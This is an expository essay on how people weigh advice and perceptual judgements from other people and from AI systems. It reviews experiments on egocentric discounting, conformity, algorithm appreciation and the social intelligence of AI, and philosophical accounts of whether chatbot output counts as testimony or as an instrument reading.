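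Suppose the passenger wants the driver to slow down and so calls out shorter distances than she believes. If he knows that she always takes off 20 metres, he can add them back and lose no information. If he knows only that she takes off 20 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 15, he should add 20 and treat the variation as extra error. The standard deviation of her error then rises from 10 to √(10² + 15²), or about 18, and the weight he should give her estimate falls from 0.8 to about 0.55.

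People pay attention to an adviser's motives. *Disentangling the contribution of individual and social learning processes in human advice-taking* (Pereg, Hertz and colleagues, 2024) describes a lottery game by Diaconescu and colleagues in which the adviser's intention to help kept changing, and players adjusted how much they relied on the advice. It also describes a study in which people with high levels of paranoia were less likely than others to follow advice, but just as likely to copy a choice they had observed. This difference makes sense for people who suspect others of bad intentions, because an adviser can try to mislead them, while a player who is only making her own choice usually has no reason to.

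Checking independence is harder with people than with instruments. An engineer can find out whether two sensors share a camera, and that won't change unless someone rewires the car. But a passenger's judgement can stop being independent during a conversation. If the driver says "About a hundred metres, I think" and she answers "Yes, about a hundred", she may have judged the distance herself or just agreed with him. He would learn more by asking for her estimate before giving his own, which is why it matters that participants in Bahrami's experiment made their first choices privately.

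People don't seem to be very good at combining another's judgement with their own. They can easily see that opinions agree, but they usually can't see why. In 2009, Ilan Yaniv, Shoham Choshen-Hillel and Maxim Milyavsky asked people to revise estimates of the calories in food after seeing other people's opinions. When those opinions agreed only because of how the experimenters had selected them, people gave less accurate answers and were more confident in them.

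### Weight on advice

To measure how much people use advice, psychologists ask for an estimate, show them someone else's and let them revise. The *weight on advice* is the share of the distance they move:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the driver first estimates 100 metres, is told 140 and settles on 112, his weight on advice is 12/40, or 0.3. The weight would be 0 if he stayed at 100 and 1 if he adopted 140. With the standard deviations and independent errors of the first example, the best weight is 0.8. If the adviser also says 100, the measure is undefined because the formula divides by zero, even though the driver may have good reason to be surer than before.

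Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger found in 2000 that people typically give their own estimate more weight than an adviser's, even when they have no good reason to think themselves more accurate. They called this *egocentric discounting* and suggested that it happens because people have access to their own reasons but not to the adviser's. In such studies, the average weight on advice is often around 0.3, which means moving 30% of the way from one's own estimate to the adviser's. Jack Soll and Richard Larrick (2009) found that many people keep their first estimate while others go about halfway, so the average doesn't describe what most people do.

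Giving advice little weight isn't always a mistake, since a person may know more than their adviser. But when two people advise each other, they can't both be the more reliable one.

Discounting advice does the most harm when the adviser is much better than the person being advised. If the driver's and the passenger's estimates both have standard deviations of 20 and independent errors, weighting them equally reduces his standard deviation to about 14.1, and giving her estimate a weight of 0.3 reduces it only slightly less, to about 15.2. If her standard deviation is 10, a weight of 0.3 leaves his at about 14.3, when he could have had 10 by adopting her estimate.

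Giving everyone equal weight is also a mistake when people differ in ability. In that last case, equal weighting gives about 11.2, which is better than discounting but still worse than listening only to the passenger. *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures* (Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues, 2015) found that people lean towards equal weights anyway. *Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions* (Medical Xpress, 2015) describes the experiment, in which 98 men in Denmark, Iran and China worked in pairs on a task much like that of Bahrami and colleagues. Each pair did the task 256 times. When the two disagreed, one of them, chosen at random, decided for both.

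The better partner was right in about 70% of these disagreements but took the other's answer in more than 40% of them. The weaker partner was right in about 30% but took the better partner's answer in only about half. The pattern persisted when the men could see how well each was doing, when the experimenters secretly made the task harder for the weaker partner, and when correct answers earned money.

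Medical Xpress calls 30% the logical rate for the better partner to give way, but that is right only if he can tell in which 30% of cases he is wrong. If he knew only that he was the better one, he should never give way, because he would then be right 70% of the time, compared with 58% if he gave way in a random 30% of cases and 54% if he did so in a random 40%. The men also stated their confidence, which would have helped them identify some of the cases in which to give way, so the ideal rate probably lies between 0 and 30%. This makes the direction of the bias clearer than its size. Also, a study of 98 men is weak evidence for a universal human trait, even if the three countries did not differ significantly.

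Egocentric discounting could explain why the weaker partners held on to their own answers, but not why the better partners gave way so often. It may matter that the men in pairs were deciding for someone else too, whereas someone who revises a private estimate affects only himself. Bahador Bahrami, who worked on both experiments with pairs, suggests that people may want to share the blame for errors or avoid excluding a partner.

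### Agreeing for reasons other than accuracy

People may move towards a partner's view to include him or to reciprocate, whether or not he is right. A driver might take his passenger's route to keep the peace because she accepted his choice of restaurant, though that is no evidence that her route is better. In 2018, Ali Mahmoodi, Bahador Bahrami and Carsten Mehring had people make visual estimates and watch how a supposed partner used them. People moved further towards a partner who had moved towards them than towards one who had ignored them. This difference disappeared when they believed that the partner was a computer.

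Pressure to conform can lead people to give answers that contradict clear evidence. In the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked people to say aloud which of three lines matched another in length, after several of his assistants had all given the same obviously wrong answer. About a third of the responses in these rounds followed the group. Far fewer did when people wrote their answers privately, which suggests that many had known the right answer but had not wanted to stand out.

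Psychologists call this *normative* conformity, and contrast it with *informational* conformity, in which people follow others because they think they are right. In *Co-perceiving*, Deroy, Longin and Bahrami (2024) argue that informational conformity can make perception more accurate, and cite the gains in Bahrami's pairs. They also report that people adjust more when a scene is hard to make out, they are unsure of what they saw, or the other person is more confident. These adjustments fit the reliability rule, provided the other person's confidence is justified. Both kinds of conformity can produce the same answer, so an experimenter who wants to tell them apart has to vary something, such as privacy, that affects the pressure but not the evidence.

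### Looking at the same thing

A driver can treat his passenger's disagreement as evidence only if he assumes they are both judging the distance to the same obstacle. If he says 100 metres and she says 140, he may be looking at a fallen branch and she at a parked car behind it, in which case both could be right.

Deroy and colleagues use *co-perception* to mean awareness that someone else is perceiving the same part of one's surroundings. In their example, bus passengers look up at one another when a fire alarm goes off because they assume everyone heard it. A passenger who reads a flood warning on her own phone doesn't look round to see whether the others saw it too. Co-perception requires only one person to be aware that both are perceiving the same thing, whereas joint attention requires both to know that they are attending to it together.

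Knowing whether the passenger can also see an object helps the driver interpret her silence. He can learn something about a cyclist from her silence only if she can see the cyclist too. If a door pillar blocks her view, he should probably tell her what he sees before he asks for advice.

Some experiments suggest that shared viewing also affects perception itself. In one by Seow and Fleming, people looked for barely visible patterns on one side of a room while a computer-drawn figure was present. They made fewer errors when the figure faced that side without a blindfold and so seemed to see the patterns too. Battich and colleagues used an illusion in which extra beeps make people miscount flashes. People answered faster, and made no more mistakes, when someone else was watching the same flashes.

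Other studies have found no such advantage, and one found a difference in brain activity but none in performance. Deroy and colleagues respond that perception only marks objects as common or private, and that the situation then determines which take priority. They expect common objects to take priority when people cooperate, and private ones when people compete, as when only one of two rivals has seen some food. These predictions can be tested, but the account is much harder to refute for neutral situations, where it allows for either an advantage or no difference.

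People who view something under the same conditions are also more likely to make the same errors. The passenger's estimate is useful to the driver because she is looking at the same obstacle, but she sees it through the same fog and windscreen. Fog affects a radar sensor less, so the sensor's errors may correlate less with the driver's. If so, the sensor could improve his estimate more than the passenger does, even if it were somewhat less accurate than she is.

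### Is learning from others a special kind of learning?

People may have special ways of weighing information from others, but Heyes (2012) argues in *What's Social About Social Learning?* that they learn from it through ordinary mental processes. Animals learn from one another and from their own trials by the same process, which links events that predict each other. Only the *input mechanisms*, meaning what an animal perceives, attends to and is motivated by, can be specialised for learning from others.

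Her evidence includes a comparison of 62 primate species, which found that those that learn more from others also learn more by themselves. Even solitary animals can learn by watching. Four red-footed tortoises with no demonstration all failed to get round a fence to food, but all four that had first watched a trained tortoise succeeded. Learning from others also has the typical features of learning by association. A rat that smells a food on another rat's breath comes to prefer that food, but less so if a second smell that it already associates with rat breath is also present.

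Experience can affect whom an animal learns from. Heyes describes doves from two colonies, one that feeds together peacefully and one whose members fight over food. Doves from the peaceful colony learned the location of food more readily from other doves, while doves from the other colony learned it more readily from grackles, a different species that they feed alongside. The two colonies were not genetically distinct, so the birds had probably learned whom to watch.

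Reader (2016), in *Animal social learning*, agrees that ordinary processes may explain much of this, but also expects some evolved specialisation. He argues that natural selection has shaped animal communication and other learning in many ways, so it would be very surprising if it had never favoured a readiness to learn from useful social cues. He adds that specialised input would still be important. He also warns that explanations by association can become plausible but untested stories, which critics have long complained about in evolutionary explanations.

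Their dispute bears on advice only indirectly, because Heyes excludes learning through language and other deliberate communication. The experiment by Pereg and colleagues comes closer to advice. On each round, 153 people chose between two cards that paid a dollar or nothing. A computer-controlled "teacher" picked a card every round but showed its pick on only 60% of them. People chose the teacher's card 66% of the time when they could see the pick and 48% when they couldn't.

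The model that best explained their choices gave an advised card the value:

value = ω × (what the card has paid) + (1 − ω) × (what following this teacher has paid) + φ

People learned both payoffs in the same way, by comparing what they expected with what they got, which fits Heyes's view. The weight ω was about 0.7, so they relied mostly on their own experience of the cards. The last term, φ, was a constant bonus of about 0.2 for any advised card, however good or bad the teacher had been. Other things being equal, this bonus is enough to offset a card paying out 28 percentage points less often than the alternative. People also favoured the advised card the first time they met a teacher, before they could have learned anything about that teacher.

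The constant bonus is the effect most likely to be specifically social. It could be an evolved readiness to trust teachers, or a habit that people acquire because most of the advice they get is good, as the doves acquired theirs. The experiment does not show which explanation is right. When Pereg and colleagues replaced the teacher with a lottery wheel, people still favoured the recommended card, though less strongly. A computer generated the recommendations in both cases, so the difference came from how the researchers presented the source.

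## Do people weigh AI advice as they weigh a person's?

Researchers usually compare human and artificial advisers by keeping the advice the same and changing only what they tell people about its source. Any difference in how people respond must then come from their beliefs about the source. They may think it is more accurate, in which case they should give it more weight under the reliability rule. They may also respond to its being a person, regardless of how accurate they think it is, which only a social integration rule would explain. Most of the experiments show some difference between the two sources, but few can separate these explanations.

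### The same choices, different confidence

When two people combine their judgements, much of the benefit comes from knowing how sure the other one is. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments on how people judge a machine's confidence. In the first, 113 people looked at pairs of black-and-white noise patterns and picked the one with faint stripes. A program adjusted the stripes until each person was right roughly 60% to 75% of the time.

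Each person then watched another participant make 88 such choices and a robot make 88. Colombatto and Fleming generated both sets from one earlier participant's record, so the robot and the person were equally accurate and fast. After every choice, people rated how confident the chooser seemed, from 0 to 100. On average they gave the robot 54 and the person 46.

Four other experiments used the same method with different tasks or descriptions:

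| Task | People | Artificial source | Confidence of artificial source | Confidence of person | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the stripes, human timing | 113 | Robot | 54.18 | 45.65 | 8.53 |
| Find the stripes, machine timing | 109 | Robot | 64.15 | 52.08 | 12.07 |
| Find the stripes, machine timing, no pictures of the sources | 56 | Computer algorithm | 56.83 | 48.04 | 8.79 |
| Compare the populations of two countries | 59 | Computer algorithm | 63.15 | 59.12 | 4.03 |
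| Name the emotion in a face | 60 | Computer algorithm | 69.9 | 70.3 | −0.4 |

People were fairly good judges in other respects. They rated both sources as more confident when the choice was correct or quick. They also rated them as more confident on easier patterns, but only when the choice was correct. People's own confidence works much the same way, presumably because they tend to notice when they get an easy pattern wrong.

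Speed is a reasonable sign of confidence in people, who often hesitate when they are unsure. In software, speed may mean nothing, because a detector can take the same fraction of a second over a clear pedestrian as over a doubtful shadow. A driver who assumes that an instant warning from his assistant is a confident one is applying a social rule he learned from people. In the first experiment, however, the robot's timing came from a person, so speed was as good a cue for the robot as for the human.

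In the fifth experiment, Colombatto and Fleming tested whether people also take more advice from a machine. They had 52 participants look for the stripes, see an adviser's choice, and then decide whether to change their own. Participants disagreed with the adviser in 36% of rounds and changed their answer in about 30% of those. They changed it more often when the adviser was a computer algorithm than when it was another participant, although the two were equally accurate. The direction of this difference is clearer than its size, because the averages from the statistical model don't fit the overall rate of 30%.

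The reliability rule could produce the same result. Colombatto and Fleming described the human adviser as someone who had previously completed the task, and the algorithm as one "built and trained to complete this task". People would expect the algorithm to do better, given those descriptions. Participants saw their total score every 11 rounds but not the answer to each round, so they had little chance to find out that the algorithm was no better than the person. A person with months of training on the task would have been a fairer comparison.

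### How much of the difference is believed accuracy?

Colombatto and Fleming tested directly whether a reputation for accuracy raises how confident people think a source is. In their last experiment, 57 people watched two algorithms look for the stripes and saw after each choice whether it was right. One algorithm was right 79% of the time and the other 54%. Both were then right 65% of the time, and people rated how confident each algorithm was without seeing whether its choices were right. They gave the algorithm with the better record 58.9 and the other 55.1.

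Believed accuracy can therefore raise attributed confidence, but this experiment had no human source, so it doesn't show that believed accuracy explains the whole difference between humans and machines. A 25-point difference in observed accuracy changed the confidence ratings by less than 4 points, whereas people rated the artificial source 8 to 12 points higher than the person when both looked for stripes. If believed accuracy explains that gap too, people must start with a stronger belief in machines' accuracy than they can learn from watching 44 choices. This is quite possible, since they have spent years hearing about machines, but nobody measured that initial belief.

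The change in ratings over time supports the idea that prior beliefs help explain the difference. In the first experiment, the difference was largest at the beginning, especially for people who had just watched the human, and it shrank but did not disappear as people saw more of the robot's choices. Colombatto and Fleming suspect that people expect machines to be accurate and also tend more generally to see them as confident. They point to the emotion task, where they think people probably expected humans to do better but did not rate them as more confident.

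That argument depends on what people expected, and their other answers suggest they expected something else. After the emotion task, people rated the person and the algorithm as about equally competent. If they had thought so all along, their beliefs about accuracy would be enough to explain why they reported equal confidence in the two. People also gave higher ratings to whichever source they saw second.

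### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Earlier research described differences in both directions. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it does better than a human forecaster. In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from people, which they called *algorithm appreciation*.

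The two findings are compatible if people start with high expectations of algorithms and lower them sharply after a mistake. An invented example shows that the reliability rule can produce both. Suppose a driver thinks that 90% of obstacle detectors are sound and 10% are faulty, and that 5% of a sound detector's warnings are false, compared with 50% of a faulty one's. He also thinks that 20% of any passenger's warnings are false. He expects 9.5% of a new detector's warnings to be false, so he trusts it more than a passenger.

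After one false alarm, the chance that his detector is faulty rises from 10% to about 53%, and he should expect about 29% of its warnings to be false. He now has good reason to prefer the passenger. One false alarm from her would not change his opinion of her, because he already assumed that all passengers make such mistakes. He applies the same rule to both sources but started with different beliefs about how their errors arise.

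This does not explain all of algorithm aversion. Some people in the 2015 experiments saw both an algorithm's record and a human's, and avoided the algorithm even though its record was better. People who only wanted accuracy should have chosen the algorithm.

Others have proposed that people prefer algorithms for measurable questions and humans for matters of taste or feeling. The results in Colombatto and Fleming's table fit this proposal, but those in *Conforming to AI vs. humans* (Lee, Oh and Jeong, 2026) mostly do not.

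### Conforming to chatbots and to people

Lee and colleagues ran their experiment online with 354 adults in South Korea between November 2025 and January 2026. Each participant made eight judgements on a ten-point scale. Four had measurable answers, such as the length of a person's arm or the number of blue shapes in a picture. The other four required interpretation, such as whether someone in a photo looked cautious or flexible.

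After each first judgement, people saw four numerical opinions, rated how credible each was, and judged again. The same opinions appeared next to common Korean names and person icons for 187 people, and next to the names and logos of well-known AI services for the other 167.

Lee and colleagues measured conformity by how much closer people came to the average of the four opinions:

conformity = (distance before − distance after) / (distance before + distance after)

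If someone first answers 4, sees opinions that average 6.2, and then answers 5, the distance between their answer and the average falls from 2.2 to 1.2. Their conformity is 1.0/3.4, or about 0.29, but their weight on advice is 1.0/2.2, or about 0.45, so the two measures are not interchangeable.

People conformed more to the AI services than to the named humans, by about 0.05 on this scale. The difference remained when the analysis controlled for how credible people had found the opinions. Beliefs about accuracy could still explain it, because a seven-point credibility rating captures only part of what someone believes about accuracy. The comparison was also between famous services and strangers with common names. Someone may find an opinion from either equally credible and still be surer of a source they have used every day for a year.

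The type of task did not significantly affect the preference for AI. When Lee and colleagues analyzed each type separately, they found a clear preference for AI only when the task was counting shapes. They had not planned this comparison, so the result may not replicate.

Lee and colleagues also asked people how often others ignored them or left them out. Those who reported more exclusion conformed less to the AI services, by 0.07 for each point on the exclusion scale. For human opinions, the figure was practically zero (0.001). The pattern was the same for loneliness. The researchers did not exclude anyone experimentally, so people with different answers may have differed in other ways too.

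Lee and colleagues had expected exclusion to matter more for conformity to humans, because earlier research suggested that excluded people conform in order to be accepted. They suggest that excluded people conformed less to AI because it cannot offer acceptance, which makes them more sceptical of it or less interested in it. But if conforming to AI brings no social reward, one would expect exclusion to make no difference. The finding is also hard to reconcile with Epley and colleagues' theory that lonely people are more inclined to treat machines as people, unless seeing a machine as humanlike gives people no reason to believe it.

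Under the reliability rule, loneliness should affect how people weigh AI advice only if lonely people think AI is less accurate. That can't be ruled out here, because the reported analysis of exclusion did not include the credibility ratings. The earlier finding about returning favours is better evidence of a social rule. People moved towards a human partner's estimates in return for being listened to, but didn't do so for a computer. The reliability rule doesn't explain returning the favour, because whether a partner has listened to you doesn't show how well they judge distances.

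### What many studies show together

*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combined 146 studies in which people dealt with a human or an artificial partner, such as a chatbot, a virtual character or a robot. It included only studies in which the human and artificial partners performed equally well.

Differences are given as *Hedges' g*, the difference between two averages divided by how much individual responses typically vary. A negative value means a lower average score for the artificial partner. If responses follow a bell curve, a value of −0.7 means the average response to the artificial partner is lower than about three-quarters of the responses to the human one.

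| Response | Difference (g) | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency attributed to the partner | −0.71 | −1.16 to −0.25 | 11 |
| Helping or sharing with the partner | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 9 |
| Responsibility attributed to the partner | −0.51 | −0.72 to −0.30 | 12 |
| Perceived competence of the partner | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 | 23 |
| Trust that people report | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 | 25 |
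| Trust that people show in what they do | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 |
| Social alignment with the partner | 0.00 | −0.10 to 0.09 | 22 |
| People's own task performance | 0.01 | −0.10 to 0.12 | 23 |

The evidence for "no difference" is stronger for some measures than for others. According to a separate Bayesian analysis by Zhou and colleagues, the data on social alignment are about 19 times more probable if there is no difference than if there is one. The figure is 13 for trust shown in people's actions. It is less than 3 for reported trust, so people may well report slightly less trust in artificial partners.

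These results fit the idea that people can rely on a source without regarding it as much of an agent. But when sharing money, people care a good deal about whether their partner is a person. In the dictator game, where one player decides how to split a sum and the other has no say, people give less to a machine. The reliability rule cannot explain this difference, because the game involves no advice.

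The averages in the table come from partly different sets of studies, so they don't show that the same people thought artificial partners were less competent but trusted them just as much. The lower ratings for competence also seem to contradict Colombatto and Fleming, whose participants thought the robot was more competent than the human. The kind of encounter may explain this. Zhou and colleagues found a difference of −0.61 when the partners looked different, but only −0.17, which could be chance, when they looked the same. The difference was also larger for physical robots than for virtual ones. People watching a robot fumble with objects may notice limitations that they wouldn't see when an algorithm highlights a picture.

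The row on social alignment is the most relevant to advice, but Zhou and colleagues combined taking a partner's advice with other behaviour, such as moving in time with the partner, keeping a distance from it and merging one's identity with it. The estimate of zero therefore does not measure how differently people weigh advice from humans and AI.

An average of zero can also hide large differences in opposite directions. Zhou and colleagues estimate that real differences between studies, rather than chance, account for about 61% of the variation between results on trust in action and 95% on agency. People may have trusted machines more in some settings and less in others.

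The biggest limitation is the age of the evidence. Zhou and colleagues searched for studies in February 2024, and none of those with generative AI met their criteria. Most of the artificial partners followed fixed rules, used older machine learning or had a hidden person controlling them, and most encounters happened only once. The results describe how people treated artificial partners before chatbots were familiar. Colombatto and Fleming's experiments are not much newer. The two researchers registered their plans for the first five by April 2023 and for the last in September 2024. Lee and colleagues' experiment, which ended in January 2026, is better evidence of how people treat AI now.

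### A demonstration with nobody acting

Researchers who study children remove the human source in a different way. In a *ghost control*, a child sees the events of a demonstration happen without anyone performing them. If the child learns as much as they would from a person, the events alone may have been enough for learning.

In *The Ghosts in the Computer* (Subiaul, Vonk and Rutherford, 2011), four-year-olds had to touch three pictures on a touch-screen in a particular order. The pictures changed places on every attempt, so the children had to remember the order of the pictures rather than a path across the screen. A child who guessed had about a one-in-six chance of getting the order right first time. In the ghost control, the computer showed the order by flashing a black border around each picture with a chime.

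In the first experiment, 49 children practised with a different set of pictures beforehand. On their first try, 43% to 50% of each group got the order right after watching the computer and 57% to 69% after watching a person, but the difference was not significant. In the second experiment, 60 children had no practice, and only 5% to 11% succeeded after watching the computer, no better than guessing.

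In the third experiment, 40 children without practice watched a person touch the pictures. 65% of the children got the order right when the border flashed around the picture the person touched, compared with 35% when it flashed around a different picture. Subiaul and colleagues conclude that children favour social over non-social sources of information.

A simpler explanation for much of this is that the children understood the person's cue better than the computer's. The person said "watch me" and touched a picture, which showed the child exactly what to do. A flashing border could mean almost anything until someone explained it or the child tried touching things. The children learned through practice what the border meant, and then learned from the computer nearly as well as from a person. Similarly, a driver may ignore an unfamiliar dashboard symbol but brake when his passenger points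 at the road, because he understands pointing. This doesn't show that he trusts her more than the sensor.

Believing that the computer was an agent did not seem to help either. Before the first experiment's ghost control, Subiaul and colleagues told some children that the computer was alive and liked to be tickled, told others that it needed power, and told the rest only to watch it. All three groups learned about equally well. In an earlier pilot, children who were told that the computer was alive learned from it, while those who were told that it was just a machine did not do reliably better than guessing. But the second group was also told that "it doesn't matter what the computer does", which may have discouraged them from paying attention.

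In all three experiments, children answered yes-or-no questions about whether the computer was alive and acted as an agent. Those who attributed more agency to it were not significantly more likely to get the order right. The groups were small, so a moderate relationship could have gone unnoticed.

### When a machine seems to understand

An AI that seems to understand people does not necessarily give them accurate advice. Mizrak, Ozer Kirgiz and Demirel (2026), in *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, tested whether people nevertheless follow an AI more when it seems to understand them. In April and May 2026, they asked 462 working adults who had recently used generative AI to pick the country with the larger population in each of six pairs. After each pick, a scripted message labelled as coming from an AI recommended the other country, and participants could then switch.

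For 230 people, the message recorded their answer and recommended the other country. The other 232 received a warmer message that also acknowledged their perspective, called their answer understandable and related the recommendation to it. People rated the warmer AI as more socially intelligent, at 3.46 against 2.89 on a five-point scale.

The warm message raised the odds of switching by a factor of 1.80 when people were wrong at first and 1.51 when they were right. These factors did not differ reliably. Suppose 40% of people in each group switch after the neutral message. After the warm one, about 55% of those who were wrong would correct themselves, but about 50% of those who were right would switch to a wrong answer. If 65% were right at first, the warm message would leave slightly fewer correct answers overall than the neutral one.

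That calculation depends on invented starting figures and on an AI that always disagreed with the person, so the AI's advice was right only when the person was wrong. Mizrak and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore can't say whether a warm manner makes people better or worse at telling good advice from bad. To find out, a study would have to vary the AI's accuracy independently of people's answers.

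In this experiment, people seem to have used a social cue unrelated to population figures. Mizrak and colleagues propose that participants felt the AI understood them and inferred that it was probably right. People who rated the AI as more socially intelligent also thought that it was more reliable and that its judgements deserved more weight. But they gave all these ratings after the six decisions, so they may have decided that the AI was reliable because they had followed it.

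People may have had another, more sensible reason to take understanding as a sign of accuracy. If a passenger says "I can see why you'd take that for a shadow, but it's a dog", she has considered the driver's interpretation and still disagrees, so her disagreement is stronger evidence than if she had never thought of the shadow. People may have applied this sound rule to a script, where no such consideration had taken place. The warm message was also longer and included a compliment, and either could have made it more persuasive.

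Social qualities don't all relate to advice-taking in the same way. Mizrak and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which 410 people received advice from a language model. This is evidently the experiment in Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*. People who attributed more intelligence to the model, such as the ability to reason and plan, followed its advice more, but those who attributed more feelings and experiences to it did not. The reliability rule would predict this, because reasoning ability is evidence of accuracy and feelings usually are not.

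### An experiment that could separate the two rules

An experiment to tell the two rules apart would have to make people believe that a human and an AI are equally accurate, then vary something that matters only if a source is social. Judging distances in a driving simulator would be a suitable task, because accuracy is easy to measure.

Participants would watch a trained human observer and a trained AI each estimate a hundred distances, with the true distance shown after every estimate. The researchers would use the same recorded estimates for both, in a different order. They would then ask participants how far off they expected each source to be next time, and pay them for accurate predictions. Anyone who still expected one source to be more accurate than the other would watch more rounds.

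Next, people would make their own estimates, see one source's advice and revise. If the errors were independent and typically 20 metres for people and 10 metres for each source, the best weight on either source's advice would again be 0.8. The researchers would tell people that each source had made its estimate without seeing their estimates, so neither could have taken their view into account. This would rule out the sensible inference from the passenger's remark about the shadow.

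Some rounds would then change the source's reliability or its social behaviour, but not both:

| Change | If people use only the reliability rule | If people also use a social rule |
|---|---|---|
| Only the source's label changes | Same weight for human and AI | Different weights |
| People learn that fog blurred the source's view | Weight falls equally for both | Weight falls for both, perhaps by different amounts |
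| The source has often moved towards the person's own estimates in another task | No change | More weight for the human, and for the AI if people apply the rule to it |
| The source adds a warm remark about the person's effort | No change | More weight for the human, and for the AI if people apply the rule to it |

The fog would show whether people were paying attention to reliability at all. If they weren't, finding no differences in the other rows would mean little.

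Even a difference in the first row could have a reasonable explanation. People might believe that both sources have been equally accurate so far but expect the AI to fail suddenly on an unusual road. The researchers could reduce this problem by drawing all the test scenes from the same set as the practice scenes and telling people so.

The model by Pereg and colleagues, which adds a constant bonus to any advised option, could further test whether people weigh AI and human advice differently. This bonus should persist as people see the results of the advice, whereas an initial belief that AI is more accurate should fade. In their experiment, people's tendency to follow advice was quite stable from one day to the next, with a correlation of 0.73 between the two sessions. A study could therefore have the same people work with a human adviser on one day and an AI on another, in random order,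 and compare the bonus each person gives to the two sources.

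## Should an AI system's output be believed as testimony or as an instrument reading?

Experiments can show how much weight people give to AI advice, but not whether they have good reason to believe it. Philosophers have separate accounts of when it is reasonable to believe *testimony*, which comes from a speaker who stands behind the claim, and when it is reasonable to hold an *instrument-based belief*, which comes from something like a clock or a thermometer. Chatbots fit neither account well, and philosophers disagree about whether to add a category, broaden an existing one or stop classifying by source.

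### What justifies each kind of belief

When a thermometer shows 26°, most people believe the room is 26°. *Taking It Not at Face Value* (Iizuka, 2024) starts from Ernest Sosa's account of when people have good reason to believe such a reading. The thermometer has to be reliable in the situation, and the person needs some basis for assuming that it is, such as having seen it work many times or heard from others that it works.

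Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller object that no instrument is perfectly accurate, so on this account nobody could justifiably believe a clock. Iizuka replies that someone who sees 1:55:06 on a clock normally concludes only that it is about 1:55. People always interpret an instrument's output, and they can learn from one that is always wrong. Someone who sets a clock ten minutes ahead to avoid being late can still tell the time by subtracting ten. Iizuka therefore requires *stability*, a constant relation between the output and the world, instead of reliability. A clock that is sometimes five minutes slow and sometimes four hours fast is useless because nobody can correct for it.

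*El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios producidos por IA* (Álvarez and Espinosa, 2024) distinguishes three views of what justifies believing testimony. Suppose a passenger tells a driver that there is a dog ahead. *Reductionists* think the driver needs independent evidence that the passenger is reliable, such as his experience of her past warnings. On the *assurance view*, she guarantees the truth of what she says by telling him, and he can believe her because of that guarantee, without treating it as evidence. On the *inheritance view*, whatever justified her belief, here the sight of the dog, now justifies his.

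Álvarez and Espinosa think testimony depends on trust and the social rules behind it. The hearer expects the speaker to be honest because he depends on her, and she risks her reputation if she isn't.

The distinction between a speaker and an instrument matters little to a reductionist, because both need a good record to be believed. It matters a great deal on the assurance view, because an instrument can't guarantee anything.

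### Why a chatbot fits neither account

Suppose one person asks a friend who the 39th president of the United States was, another asks ChatGPT, and both get the answer "Jimmy Carter". Iizuka reports Christopher Green's argument that machine output can be testimony in such cases, because the two hearers have the same experience, use the same abilities and form the same belief. But Scrabble tiles that fell by chance into the words "Jimmy Carter" could produce the same experience without giving anyone a reason to believe the answer.

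Most accounts of testimony require something of the speaker, such as a belief, an intention to inform or responsibility for the truth of the claim. Magnus argues in *On trusting chatbots* that chatbots can't be sincere because they lack beliefs in the usual sense, and sincerity requires that what one says could differ from what one believes. Álvarez and Espinosa cite a similar argument that Bernard Williams made about machines in 1973. Williams thought that a machine whose output doesn't match its internal state has only broken down, whereas a person can say what she doesn't believe without any malfunction.

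Chatbots are also hard to treat as instruments. Magnus points out that no single figure describes their reliability, because accuracy depends on the product, the topic and the wording of the question, and companies keep changing the products. Suppose a chatbot answers 98% of common questions correctly but only 30% of rare ones, and 90% of questions are common. Its overall accuracy is about 91%. A user who knows only this figure will trust its answers to rare questions far too much, and those answers look just like the others. A thermometer also fails outside a certain range, but its scale shows where that range ends.

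### A third category

Freiman concludes that the beliefs people form from chatbots' statements belong in a separate category, *technology-based beliefs*. Like an instrument, a chatbot is not human, but its output is in ordinary language, like testimony. He wants to keep human speakers distinct from machines while letting philosophers examine the content of the machines' sentences, which accounts of instruments usually leave out.

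The category describes chatbots correctly, but that isn't enough to decide when to believe them. Iizuka complains that Freiman gives only a rough sketch, without conditions for a technology-based belief to be justified. It may also be hard to find conditions that suit everything in the category. It includes both a car that plays a recorded "Obstacle, forty metres" when its sensor detects something and a chatbot that explains why brakes go soft, because both deliver sentences from a non-human source. The driver can judge the recording by testing the sensor, but no comparable test covers everything he might ask the chatbot.

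### Sorting by how the user takes the output

Iizuka proposes classifying beliefs by what the user does with the output. A user who takes the output at face value regards its source as a testifier, while one who infers something else from it regards the source as an instrument, even if the source is a person.

Iizuka gives the example of a visitor who sees all colours reversed and calls the clear sky yellow. A researcher who has studied him can learn from that statement that the sky is blue. Joseph Kennedy is said to have sold his shares after a shoeshine boy recommended buying stocks, because he took the boy's enthusiasm as a sign that prices would soon fall.

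People can use chatbots in the same way. ChatGPT often translated "defeat", a technical term in the theory of knowledge, as Japanese words for losing a battle or a lawsuit. A translator who has noticed the pattern can substitute the right word. Iizuka thinks this approach suits chatbots better than people, because it would be rude to ask a person the same question in twenty slightly different ways, and because millions of users of one chatbot can share what they learn about its quirks.

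Some users take a chatbot's answers at face value but ignore those that seem wrong. Iizuka models this with two numbers. The chatbot's answer is true with probability a, and the user judges correctly whether it is true with probability b. The chance that an answer he accepts is true is then:

P(true | accepted) = ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

If the chatbot is right only 60% of the time and the user judges correctly 90% of the time, about 93% of the answers he accepts are true. Most of this accuracy comes from the user's judgment, since the figure would be only 69% if he judged correctly 60% of the time.

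The formula also assumes that he is as good at spotting false answers as at recognising true ones. With a fluent chatbot, he may accept 90% of the true answers but also 40% of the false ones, so only about 77% of the answers he accepts are true. Iizuka acknowledges that nobody knew how well people's filters work on chatbots, and that seeing a chatbot as human might lead people to use the wrong filter.

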